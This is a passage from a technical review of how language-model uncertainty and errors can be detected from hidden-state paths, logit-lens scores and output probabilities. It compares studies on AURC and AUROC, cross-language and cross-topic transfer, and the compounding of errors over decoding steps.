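Eusebi and colleagues tested how well the classifier could decide which questions a model should leave unanswered. They measured this with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, we rank the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate if the model gave only the top one, the top two and so on up to all of them, and average these rates. A lower AURC is better. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If the wrong answer ranks last, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it ranks first, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52.

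The expected AURC of a random ranking equals the overall error rate. AURC therefore depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how well the score ranks its answers, unlike AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

The tests covered nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and five tasks, each with 10,000 four-option questions. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 100, for six of the 45 model-task pairs. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, in HaluDial a reply in a dialogue, and in HaluSum a summary of a document.

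| Model and task | MSP | Path features only | Path features and MSP | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 30.1 | 30.5 | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MMLU | 11.6 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluDial | 17.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

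The full classifier beat the MSP in 41 combinations, by up to 21.8 points. The gains varied greatly by task. On HaluSum they ranged from 9.7 to 21.1 points, but on the reading-comprehension task CosmosQA no model gained a full point, and three did very slightly worse. Gains were largest where the MSP did worst, partly because an AURC that is already low has little room to improve.

The path features alone still beat the MSP in 35 combinations, including all 15 for the three models with 70 billion parameters or more. On HaluSum, adding the MSP to the path features changed the AURC by less than one point in every model, so the path features account for nearly all of the improvement on that task.

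A larger classifier trained on the raw hidden states of all layers usually did better still. Eusebi and colleagues say that their classifier matched or outperformed the larger one in 24 combinations. Their figures show their classifier ahead in 9, level in 1 and behind in 35, so the count of 24 treats a deficit of up to one point as a match. On HaluSum, the raw-state classifier was ahead for every model, by 2.8 to 14.5 points. The path features are easier to interpret, but they leave out much of the information about errors that the hidden states contain.

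The MSP is also a weak baseline, since it is not trained on right and wrong answers and uses only one of the four option probabilities. Eusebi and colleagues do not test a classifier trained on all four, which could learn, for example, that a model is often wrong when it confidently answers "A".

### Answers with the same confidence

Eusebi and colleagues tested whether the path contains information about correctness that the MSP doesn't. They sorted answers into bins by MSP and computed the AUROC within each bin. Outside the most confident bin, the MSP scored only about 0.5 to 0.6, while the path classifier did better in nearly every bin. The MSP's low scores are unsurprising because answers in the same bin have nearly the same MSP. The path classifier's result is the study's best evidence that right and wrong answers with similar confidence can take different paths.

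They also compared two answers from Qwen2.5-14B, one right and one wrong, that both had an MSP of about 0.97. Only the wrong answer's path already pointed towards its endpoint in the first 30 percent of the layers. The right answer covered more of its path early, while the wrong answer covered more of its path late and was unusually straight in the second half. Because this is a single pair, the comparison illustrates the method but doesn't establish a pattern.

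In a larger comparison, Eusebi and colleagues used 100 pairs of confident answers from Llama-3.2-3B, matched to within 0.02 in MSP. The paths differed mainly in the second half of the layers, especially in the relative size of the updates. But the researchers used only pairs that the classifier had judged correctly, and from those they chose the ones with the largest difference in estimated error probability. The comparison therefore shows which features the classifier relies on when it succeeds, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

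The features that predict an error depend on the task. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, large updates in the last quarter of the layers predicted errors, and coherent paths predicted right answers. On CosmosQA, the weights were smaller, and sideways movement in the middle layers had the strongest one. Eusebi and colleagues describe the HaluSum errors as premature commitment followed by a late correction. One of their weights fits poorly with this description, because paths that were closer to their final direction in the middle layers were less likely to end in an error.

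The classifiers also transferred poorly. When Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the path features beat the MSP in only some cases. The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) is more general. After training on one reasoning benchmark, it could select correct answers on other reasoning benchmarks and on factual tasks. But it uses the position of the hidden states as well as their movement, and it judges answers supplied to the model rather than ones the model is about to give. If the differences in path change from task to task, they can still help detect errors on each task, but they are weaker evidence that models process doubt in a characteristic way.

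### Confidence in the last few layers

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers shortly before the output. They normalize a layer's hidden state as the model does at the output, which gives a vector z, and use the logit lens to find the leading token. The score is

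g = (w · z)² / |z|²

where w is the leading token's row in the unembedding matrix. It is high when the state points strongly towards that token. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics and commonsense questions, so the score covers many decoding steps.

For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.653 two layers before the last to 0.692 one layer before it and 0.749 at the last layer. The last layer was the best of the three in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better one layer earlier on both mathematics datasets, for example 0.743 against 0.712 on GSM8K. These measurements cover only the last three layers, although Liu and colleagues describe the signal as emerging well before the final layer.

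The result agrees with that of Kim and colleagues, whose curves for right and wrong answers rise together and differ mainly in the level they reach. It differs from that of Cohen and colleagues, whose trained probes worked best between half and three quarters of the way through the layers. A probe can learn whatever format a middle layer uses, while the logit lens works best close to the output.

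Liu and colleagues also used the score to steer the model, moving hidden states at each decoding step in the direction that raises g. With Qwen2.5-3B on 229 commonsense questions, steering the lower layers produced one more right answer than ordinary decoding, and steering the middle or upper layers produced two more. These differences are too small to show at what depth confidence influences the answer.

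### How both findings can be true

Two answers can have identical tuned-lens curves but different paths through the layers. For a four-option question, the lens reduces a hidden state with thousands of entries to four probabilities. An update that leaves the relative scores of the four letters unchanged has no effect on the curve, but it can still change the path's curvature and coherence.

Averaging also hides differences that a classifier can use. Suppose 20 independent features each separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. Plots of their averages would look similar for the two groups, but if the features are normally distributed, combining them gives an AUROC of about 0.82. The real benefit would be smaller because features from neighbouring layers overlap. The results from Jiang and colleagues' classifier suggest that even decoded probabilities can be informative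 when the classifier uses the whole curve for each answer, although their task and the kinds of wrong answer also differed.

The findings conflict less on MMLU and HellaSwag, the tasks that both studies used. On HellaSwag, Kim and colleagues found correlations between depth and error of only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two versions of Llama-3-8B, and the path features alone did slightly worse than the MSP in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.22, and the path features alone beat the MSP by 0.9 points. The path features did best on HaluSum, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

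### An experiment to decide between them

Neither study measured both decoded probabilities and path geometry on the same answers. A decisive experiment would do so as follows:

1. Run one model on a large set of multiple-choice questions that includes HaluSum, and store every hidden state and feed-forward update.
2. Pair each wrong answer with a right answer to a question from the same task, with the same chosen letter and nearly the same probabilities for all four options.
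3. For each answer, compute the prediction depth, the full tuned-lens curve and the path features.
4. Train one classifier on the curves, one on the path features and one on the last hidden state alone, using separate questions for training.
5. Compare their AUROCs on the matched pairs, and again on a task that none of them saw in training.

Matching all four probabilities is stricter than matching the MSP alone. If every classifier scored about 0.5, any difference between the paths of right and wrong answers would add no detectable information beyond the output probabilities. If only the path classifier did well, wrong answers would take a different path that the lens can't show. If the curves worked equally well, the lens could show the difference, and averaging would have hidden it. If the last hidden state did as well as the path features, right and wrong answers might differ only in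 their final states, and the experiment would give no evidence that the path itself matters.

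## Do hidden states say more than output probabilities?

Eusebi and colleagues showed that features of the path through the layers often outperform the MSP, but the output contains much more information than the MSP. The architecture partly determines how much hidden states can add to the full output, so we can work out part of the answer without experiments.

### What depth can add

The hidden states at all positions after one layer completely determine those after the next. Write C for whether the answer is right and X(l) for the hidden states of all positions after layer l. Then

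I(C; X(l+1)) ≤ I(C; X(l))

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the states reduces our uncertainty about C. The total can stay the same or fall from layer to layer, but it can't rise. It is highest in the embeddings, which are just the prompt in another form.

A later layer can make information about correctness easier for a simple probe to use without adding any new information. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is wrong exactly when they differ. Any weighted sum of the two entries has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting errors, even though together they determine whether the answer is wrong. If the next layer adds an entry that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match, a linear probe on that layer reaches an AUROC of 1.0.

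The probes in *DRIFT* and in the work of Cohen and colleagues did best in the middle layers. Their performance rises towards the middle because the layers make the information easier to use.

The limit applies to all positions taken together. A single position can gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other positions. The last token of "The capital of Australia is" starts as the embedding of "is", which is the same for every prompt that ends in "is".

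Hidden states contain no information beyond the text and the weights, because anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the answer can run the model and compute every hidden state. Every experiment on this question therefore compares what a limited classifier, trained on a few thousand examples, can extract from different forms of the data. Liang and colleagues also distinguish the information in an observation from the information that a given kind of estimator can use.

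### Recovering the last hidden state from the output

The complete output distribution reveals much more about the last hidden state than its size suggests. Write z for the normalized last hidden state and w_i for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token i. The softmax gives

ln p_i − ln p_j = (w_i − w_j) · z

so every pair of tokens gives one linear equation for z. Take a toy model with three tokens and two entries per state, and let the rows be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The state (1, 2) gives the scores 1, 2 and −3, and the probabilities 0.268, 0.727 and 0.005. Someone who sees only the probabilities can take the differences of their logs, which are −1 between the first two tokens and 4 between the first and the third. The equations z₁ − z₂ = −1 and 2z₁ + z₂ = 4 then give back z = (1, 2). Someone who sees only the MSP of 0.727 can't recover the state, because infinitely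 many states share that value.

The same calculation works for a real model if the unembedding matrix has full rank, which researchers often assume, and if no change to the state raises every token's score by the same amount. Recovering a state with 4,096 entries requires the exact probabilities of at least 4,097 tokens. The calculation can't recover the vector's original length or, in some models, the average of its entries, because normalization removes them.

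In principle, the output probabilities omit little except the contents of other layers and other positions. A middle layer may contain information that later layers cancel, and a position in the prompt may contain information that never reaches the position that produces the answer. In practice, more is lost, because rounding errors would spoil the recovery of hidden-state directions that barely affect the scores, and commercial services often reveal only a few of the highest probabilities.

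Much of the apparent gap should therefore lie between hidden states and summaries of the output. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much information the summaries lose. Its detector, LOS-Net, is a transformer with about a million parameters. It reads the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities at every decoding step, along with the probability and rank of the chosen token. The paper compares LOS-Net with other networks trained on the chosen tokens alone. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, on IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and on questions about film roles. The untrained scores include averages and extremes of the token probabilities, and the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer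 is true.

| Model and dataset | Best untrained score | Best network on chosen tokens | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.620 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Mistral-7B, film roles | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3-8B, film roles | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 |

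On IMDB, most of the improvement comes from training a classifier at all. Using the rest of the distribution adds 0.015 to 0.059 in each row, or about 0.035 on average. So a probe that beats the MSP by a few hundredths, or even by 0.2, may do so because it is trained or because the MSP omits most of the distribution. LOS-Net also discards much of the information in the distribution. It sorts the probabilities by size and loses which token each one belongs to, so nobody could reconstruct a hidden state from its input.

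### Does hidden-state entropy bound output entropy?

Gao, Gong and colleagues claim in *FLUE* (2025) that, in a model's last layers, the entropy of the hidden state is approximately an upper bound on the entropy of the output. If that held, measuring the spread of the hidden states would give an approximate limit on how uncertain the output could be.

For discrete variables, a bound of this kind follows from the rules of entropy. The entropy of the next token y can't exceed the joint entropy of y and the hidden state h, so

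H(y) ≤ H(h) + H(y | h)

where H(y | h) is the entropy that remains in the token once we know the hidden state. Gao and colleagues assume that this remainder becomes very small in the upper layers, because states there are highly informative about the output. They replace it with a small constant, δ.

The assumption is doubtful in the cases where the bound would be useful. Once the text and the weights are fixed, h has only one possible value, so H(h) is zero and H(y | h) is the entropy of the output probabilities. The last hidden state determines the probability of each token, but not which token will be sampled. For the model that gave Canberra 0.55 and Sydney 0.40, δ would have to be 1.27 bits.

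Another problem is that hidden states are continuous vectors, so Gao and colleagues estimate their entropy from a probability density, and the entropy of a density can be negative. Suppose a one-dimensional state is spread evenly over an interval of length 1/8, and the model outputs one token for the left half and another for the right half. The token's entropy is 1 bit and the remainder is zero, but the state's entropy is log2(1/8) = −3 bits, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ −3.

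The correct relation between a discrete token and a continuous state is

H(y) = H(h) + H(y | h) − H(h | y)

so the bound holds only if H(h | y), the average entropy of the states that lead to the same token, is not negative. In the example it is −4 bits. Nothing guarantees this condition, and it depends on the units. Multiplying a 4,096-entry state by 2 adds 4,096 bits to its entropy, while normalization leaves the output unchanged. Rounding the states to a grid would restore the discrete inequality, but the bound would then depend on how fine the grid is.

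Even if hidden-state entropy were a valid upper bound on output entropy, a widely spread hidden state could still produce a nearly certain output. Gao and colleagues go further and treat the two entropies as approximately equal. Their method also creates the variation it measures, rather than observing natural variation in the hidden states. It takes a range of layers whose states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, mixes those states with random weights many times during one pass, and measures how the results vary. A learned model then combines the tokens' scores into a score for the answer.

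The method can still work without the theorem, and its results are respectable. Averaged over eight models and five question-answering datasets, its AUROC was 0.79, against 0.80 for semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers. It beat semantic entropy on three of the five datasets. But with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored only 0.58 on two of them.

### Four places to observe uncertainty

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test of what hidden states add to output probabilities. They distinguish four places to observe uncertainty: the updates that attention heads and feed-forward networks write to the residual stream, the hidden state, the token distribution, and the distribution over the meanings of whole answers. Each determines the next, but each step loses information. Adding up the updates hides which part of the model made each one, the unembedding step loses the hidden state's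 length, and grouping answers by meaning ignores their wording.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B in its base and instruction-tuned versions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, MMLU and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Each model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and 20 more by sampling. The researchers then built four sets of features, each containing the one before:

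1. Eight numbers about meaning, such as the semantic entropy of the answers and the share of answers in the largest group.
2. Ten statistics of the token distributions along the greedy answer, such as mean entropy, mean MSP and the gap between the two leading tokens.
3. The hidden state at the last token of the greedy answer, compressed to 128 numbers for the Qwen models and 512 for Llama.
4. A compressed summary of how attention was spread and how large each layer's update was.

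On TriviaQA and PopQA, they trained a logistic regression followed by a small neural network to predict wrong answers from each feature set. On MMLU, they used only the logistic regression. Because the sets are nested, the difference between neighbouring columns below is the gain from the added features.

| Dataset and model | Meanings | Plus token statistics | Plus hidden state | Plus updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
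| TriviaQA, Qwen instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| PopQA, Llama instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
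| MMLU, Qwen base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Only the instruction-tuned Qwen model gained much from its hidden states. On PopQA, its AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.965, which roughly halves the share of pairs that the classifier misorders. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.884 to 0.908, which cuts that share by about a fifth. The other two models gained 0.004 to 0.008 on these datasets, and no model gained more than 0.004 on MMLU. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state, but Llama was also instruction-tuned and did not gain as much.

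They also checked the gains by freezing the classifier that used the token statistics and training a correction to it from the hidden state. The correction produced gains about as large as those in the nested comparison, so the gains don't simply come from refitting the whole classifier.

The hidden states came from layer 17 in all three models, out of 28 layers in Qwen and 32 in Llama. Liang and colleagues chose the layer for each model using separate validation questions. The token statistics came from the last layer. The comparison therefore mixes a difference in layer with a difference in format, because the hidden state is a vector and the token data are ten summary statistics. To isolate what the unembedding step loses, they would have to compare the last hidden state with the complete distribution it produces, and we expect those two to be nearly equivalent.

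The output side of the comparison had the advantage of 20 extra answers, which a system would need more compute to generate, but it lacked the full distribution and the text of the question. A hidden state at the end of an answer reflects both the question and the answer, so the probe may have partly learned which subjects the model is bad at.

Liang and colleagues computed all the features of the greedy answer by rerunning the model on the finished text. The gains are therefore additional information, as defined at the start, with a lead time of zero.

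### Confident errors and weak directions

Hidden states helped most where the output was least informative. Liang and colleagues removed answers with an MSP below a cutoff, raised the cutoff step by step, and measured how well each feature set found the remaining errors. Their measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). A random score has an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so this baseline falls as the cutoff removes errors.

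Every feature set did worse as the cutoff rose. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the order of the four sets stayed the same, and the hidden state's advantage was largest among confident answers. This agrees with Eusebi and colleagues' comparison of answers with similar confidence. On MMLU, the order changed with the cutoff, and no set was consistently best. At the highest cutoffs, some comparisons are based on fewer than 50 wrong answers.

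A hidden state could also add information because it contains directions that hardly affect the output. Ruscio and Thompson argued in March 2026 that models store uncertainty in such directions. Liang and colleagues tested this by separating the directions that account for 99 percent of the variance in the unembedding matrix from the remainder, which affects the output only weakly. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the remainder was only 145 of 3,584 directions but made up 22 percent of the hidden state's squared length. In Llama, it made up 4 percent.

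A probe on the weak directions alone predicted errors well. But a probe on the whole state did barely better than one on the strong directions, so the weak directions mostly duplicated information in the strong ones. This is evidence against the hidden state containing separate information about uncertainty that can't show up in the output. However, the split into strong and weak directions describes only what the unembedding matrix would do with a state, and in Qwen, 11 more layers change a layer-17 state before it reaches that matrix.

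Liang and colleagues also compared their classifiers with established scores that measure uncertainty at the same four places. None outperformed the classifier trained for the same place, though semantic entropy came close. A score based on the hidden states of several sampled answers did no better than chance on MMLU, where the samples produced nearly identical states, so the benefit of hidden states depends on how a method uses them.

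### Confidence outside the training subjects

All these classifiers were tested on questions like those they were trained on. A deployed system will also receive other kinds of questions, and the part of the signal that still works on those may be the part already visible in the output. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy before answering.

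They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and kept whole topics out of the training set. For each question, they defined the model's accuracy as the probability it gave to the right option. They also computed its consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log2 M

Here H is the entropy over the options, in bits, and M is the number of options. Accuracy and consistency can differ greatly. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

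The researchers added small sets of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe on its last hidden state. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics.

But the estimates often followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its estimated accuracy never fell below 25 percent, the level expected from blind guessing, even for the many questions on which the model reliably picked the same wrong option. Anyone with the output probabilities could calculate consistency directly, so they would learn little from such a probe.

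In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so the probe did detect confident errors. But the held-out arithmetic category lay between the training categories in difficulty, while the held-out science and medical topics were distinct subjects. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the estimates again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, the balance shifted towards consistency as the distance from the nearest training questions grew (correlation 0.49).

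Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge and accuracy to third-person knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's own state and is available for any question, while an outside observer could also learn how accurate the model is on a familiar type of question by watching it answer similar ones. The classifiers of Liang and colleagues may depend on third-person knowledge, in which case they would perform well only on familiar subjects.

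In a further test, the researchers attached the probe halfway through the stack. It still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. So the middle layers already contain a usable forecast of how spread out the answer probabilities will be. This supports the claim that the signal appears in earlier layers, but not the claim that it adds information to the output probabilities. The study covers only short factual questions without written reasoning, in models compressed to 4 bits per weight. It also didn't test whether combining the trained confidence with the output probabilities would improve predictions on distant subjects.

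### Other languages and datasets

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, changed the language as well as the subject. They used six models of up to 14 billion parameters and three datasets: TruthfulQA, a set of English questions that invite common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA; and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Their features describe how much the hidden states and attention weights change from one selected layer to another, and include some summaries of the output probabilities. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91 percent of a sample of 180.

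The table gives the AUROC of a small neural network that used all the features, averaged over the six models.

| Training data | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.650 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.584 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| HalluScore | 0.588 | 0.676 | 0.681 |

Changing the language worsened results more than changing the dataset within Arabic. Training on the Arabic TruthfulQA gave better results on HalluScore than training on HalluScore itself, which Alansari and colleagues attribute to HalluScore's noisier questions.

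The averages hide large differences between models. A detector trained on Phi-4-mini's English answers had an AUROC of 0.780 on its Arabic answers, as good as one trained on the Arabic answers. For SILMA-9B, a model optimised for Arabic, the same change of training language reduced the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.433, which is worse than guessing. The cross-language tests also rescaled each language's features separately, so using the detector in a new language would first require a set of answers in that language, though they would not need labels.

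On English TruthfulQA, the probability features alone had an average AUROC of 0.645, and adding the hidden-state features raised it to 0.708, a larger gain than any that Liang and colleagues found. But the probability features were weak because they summarised only the highest and lowest probability in the vocabulary at each step. Across languages, the advantage of the hidden-state features narrowed, and combinations of attention and probability features matched or beat the hidden-state features more often.

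Trained detectors that use only the output also transfer poorly. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LOS-Net to answers from a new model or dataset without further training, it did better than guessing but not better than simple probability scores. After less than a minute of training on the new data, it beat those scores in 15 of 18 tests across models and 15 of 18 across datasets. Scores such as entropy are a demanding baseline for trained detectors on unfamiliar questions because they don't depend on training data.

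One way to make an internal signal travel better is to give the classifier less to memorise. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, replace the hidden states with a map of how much the layers agree. They apply a softmax to the entries of each layer's hidden state, so that each layer gives a list of positive numbers p that sum to 1. This is a mathematical device, since the entries of a hidden state are not competing options. They then compute the divergence between every pair of layers i and j:

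D(i, j) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / p_j)

The sum runs over the entries of the two lists. D is 0 if the lists are identical and grows as they differ, and D(i, j) generally does not equal D(j, i). A 32-layer model gives 1,024 such numbers, a quarter as many as there are entries in one of its hidden states. A set of small decision trees learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.

Badash and colleagues compared the agreement scores with linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B. The tasks included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and working out what a pronoun refers to. The agreement scores' AUPRC was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the probes' when training and test questions came from the same dataset, but 1.0 to 2.9 points higher when the detector was tested on a different dataset. The agreement scores gave more accurate probability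 estimates than the probes in both settings.

The pattern suggests that part of a probe's advantage on familiar data comes from details specific to that data. The agreement scores leave out some of those details, which makes them slightly less accurate on familiar data but slightly more accurate on other data. The gains in ranking are modest, and a detector that outperforms a poorly transferring probe may still be weak.

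These tests mainly compare one use of hidden states with another, so they don't establish that either use adds information beyond the output probabilities on unfamiliar data. Badash and colleagues do compare their scores with LOS-Net, which reads only output probabilities, and describe the two as performing comparably. However, they took the LOS-Net figures from the earlier publication and did not test both methods on the same answers.

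## Does uncertainty carry over from one decoding step to the next?

Most of the detectors described so far read a single position, such as the last token of an answer. But a model generates an answer over many decoding steps. Its uncertainty can be high at one step and low at the next, even though every later step depends on a guess made at the uncertain one.

### The entropy of a whole answer

Take a prompt x and an answer of T tokens, y(1) to y(T). The chain rule gives the entropy of the whole answer as a sum over decoding steps:

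H(answer | x) = Σ E[H(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))]

The entropy at each step depends on the tokens before it, so E averages over the earlier tokens that the model might have sampled.

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each as the capital of Australia, and that each name takes three tokens. The first token has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the model has produced it, the rest of the name is nearly certain, so the other two tokens have entropies of about 0 bits. The three entropies add up to about 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even choice between two cities. The last token's entropy alone would suggest that the model was sure, and the average over the three tokens is only 0.33 bits.

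A guess can also increase uncertainty at later steps. Suppose the answer goes on to give the city's population. After "Canberra", the model puts all its probability on the correct figure, but after "Sydney" it spreads its probability evenly over four figures. The entropy of this step is therefore 0 bits after "Canberra" and 2 bits after "Sydney", or 1 bit on average. Adding the 1 bit from the choice of city brings the total to 2 bits.

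No term in the sum can be negative, so the total never falls as an answer gets longer. A long answer will usually have a higher total than a short one even if both are right, partly because it can be phrased in more ways. A rising total is therefore no evidence that uncertainty builds up, which would require earlier steps to make later ones more uncertain.

*UProp* (2025), a method for agents that make a series of decisions, separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty that the step inherits. In terms of entropy, the split is

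H(y(t) | x) = E[H(y(t) | x, earlier tokens)] + I(y(t); earlier tokens | x)

A step's total uncertainty is its own uncertainty plus the part it inherits, which is the mutual information between its token and the earlier ones. Before the model has chosen a city, the second token of the name is equally likely to come from either one, so its total entropy is 1 bit, all of it inherited. The chain rule adds up only the steps' own parts. If we added the inherited parts as well, we would count the same guess three times and get 3 bits. We can't measure the inherited part from a single run because it contains only one version of the earlier tokens, so *UProp* relies on sampling.

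### What the next step receives

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how systems lose information about uncertainty when their components pass text to one another, such as a search query or an intermediate answer. The next component receives the result of an uncertain choice without the uncertainty, so it can only estimate that uncertainty again. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that carry an uncertainty score forward from methods that score each step independently.

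Within a single model, later steps can also read earlier hidden states, which may encode how close the choice between the two cities was. These states don't record the random draw, so they would be the same if a user had typed "Canberra" into the prompt. Researchers could test whether later steps use information about how close the choice was by changing the stored states but not the text, and checking whether later probabilities change. The studies below measure entropy or errors along the text, which is a less direct test.

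### Compounding errors and recovery

Errors can accumulate even if uncertainty does not. Suppose each step of a long calculation has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the steps are independent, and no error can be undone. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The model could be equally confident at every step, including the wrong ones.

The result changes a great deal if the model can recover. Let e(t) be the probability that the calculation is in error at step t, p the chance of a new error, and r the chance of recovering from one:

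e(t+1) = (1 − r) e(t) + p (1 − e(t))

The probability levels off at p / (p + r), where new errors and recoveries balance. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.05, this is about 17 percent. Starting from no errors, e reaches about 8 percent after 10 steps and is very close to its limit after 100. So 83 percent of the calculations would be on track at step 100, compared with 37 percent without recovery.

The assumption of independence fails in real models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context already contains their own errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context clearly improved the performance of Gemma 3 12B, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the task as looking up values and keeping a running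 sum, and reports that self-conditioning occurred in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters regardless of size. It disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

Self-conditioning carries over incorrect text from earlier decoding steps. A model could repeat the pattern of its earlier mistakes with high confidence, so the effect doesn't show that uncertainty persists in the hidden states.

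### Output entropy over the length of a text

There is some evidence that uncertainty grows over successive decoding steps. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the entropy of each successive word generated by GPT-2 and an older recurrent network. The entropy drifted upward as the text got longer, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would keep it constant. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern and attributes it to accumulated error. The model takes its own slightly wrong text as input, which makes its later predictions less certain. This growth appears in the output probabilities, so it can be measured without access to the hidden states.

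The pattern is not universal. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) traced four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA with greedy decoding, recording the entropy of the output and of the attention weights at every step. The table compares the first and last fifths of the answers.

| Model | Output entropy, first fifth | Output entropy, last fifth | Attention entropy, first fifth | Attention entropy, last fifth |
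|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.865 | 0.477 | 1.453 | 2.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.528 | 0.002 | 1.766 | 2.050 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.508 | 0.996 | 2.053 | 2.621 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.245 | 0.500 | 1.533 | 2.248 |

Output entropy fell in two models and roughly doubled in the other two. Average answer length ranged from 26 tokens for the DeepSeek model to 431 for Qwen. A fifth of the average DeepSeek answer is only about five tokens, and the last five may be little more than a stock ending.

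Attention entropy rose in all four models, but some increase is likely as any text gets longer. Attention spread evenly over 50 positions has an entropy of 5.6 bits, while attention spread evenly over 400 has 8.6 bits. The increase may therefore reflect the number of available positions rather than greater uncertainty.

Adeseye and colleagues also link higher output entropy to larger movements of the hidden state between tokens. Gemma had the highest average entropy and by far the largest movement, 1,601 units. But its hidden states were also the longest, at 6,420 units, so its movement relative to their length was the smallest of the four models, at 25 percent, compared with 49 percent for the DeepSeek model, 53 percent for Qwen and 74 percent for Llama. Four models are too few to establish a relationship either way, and comparing them doesn't show whether entropy changes differently in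 true and false answers.

### Entropy when reasoning goes wrong

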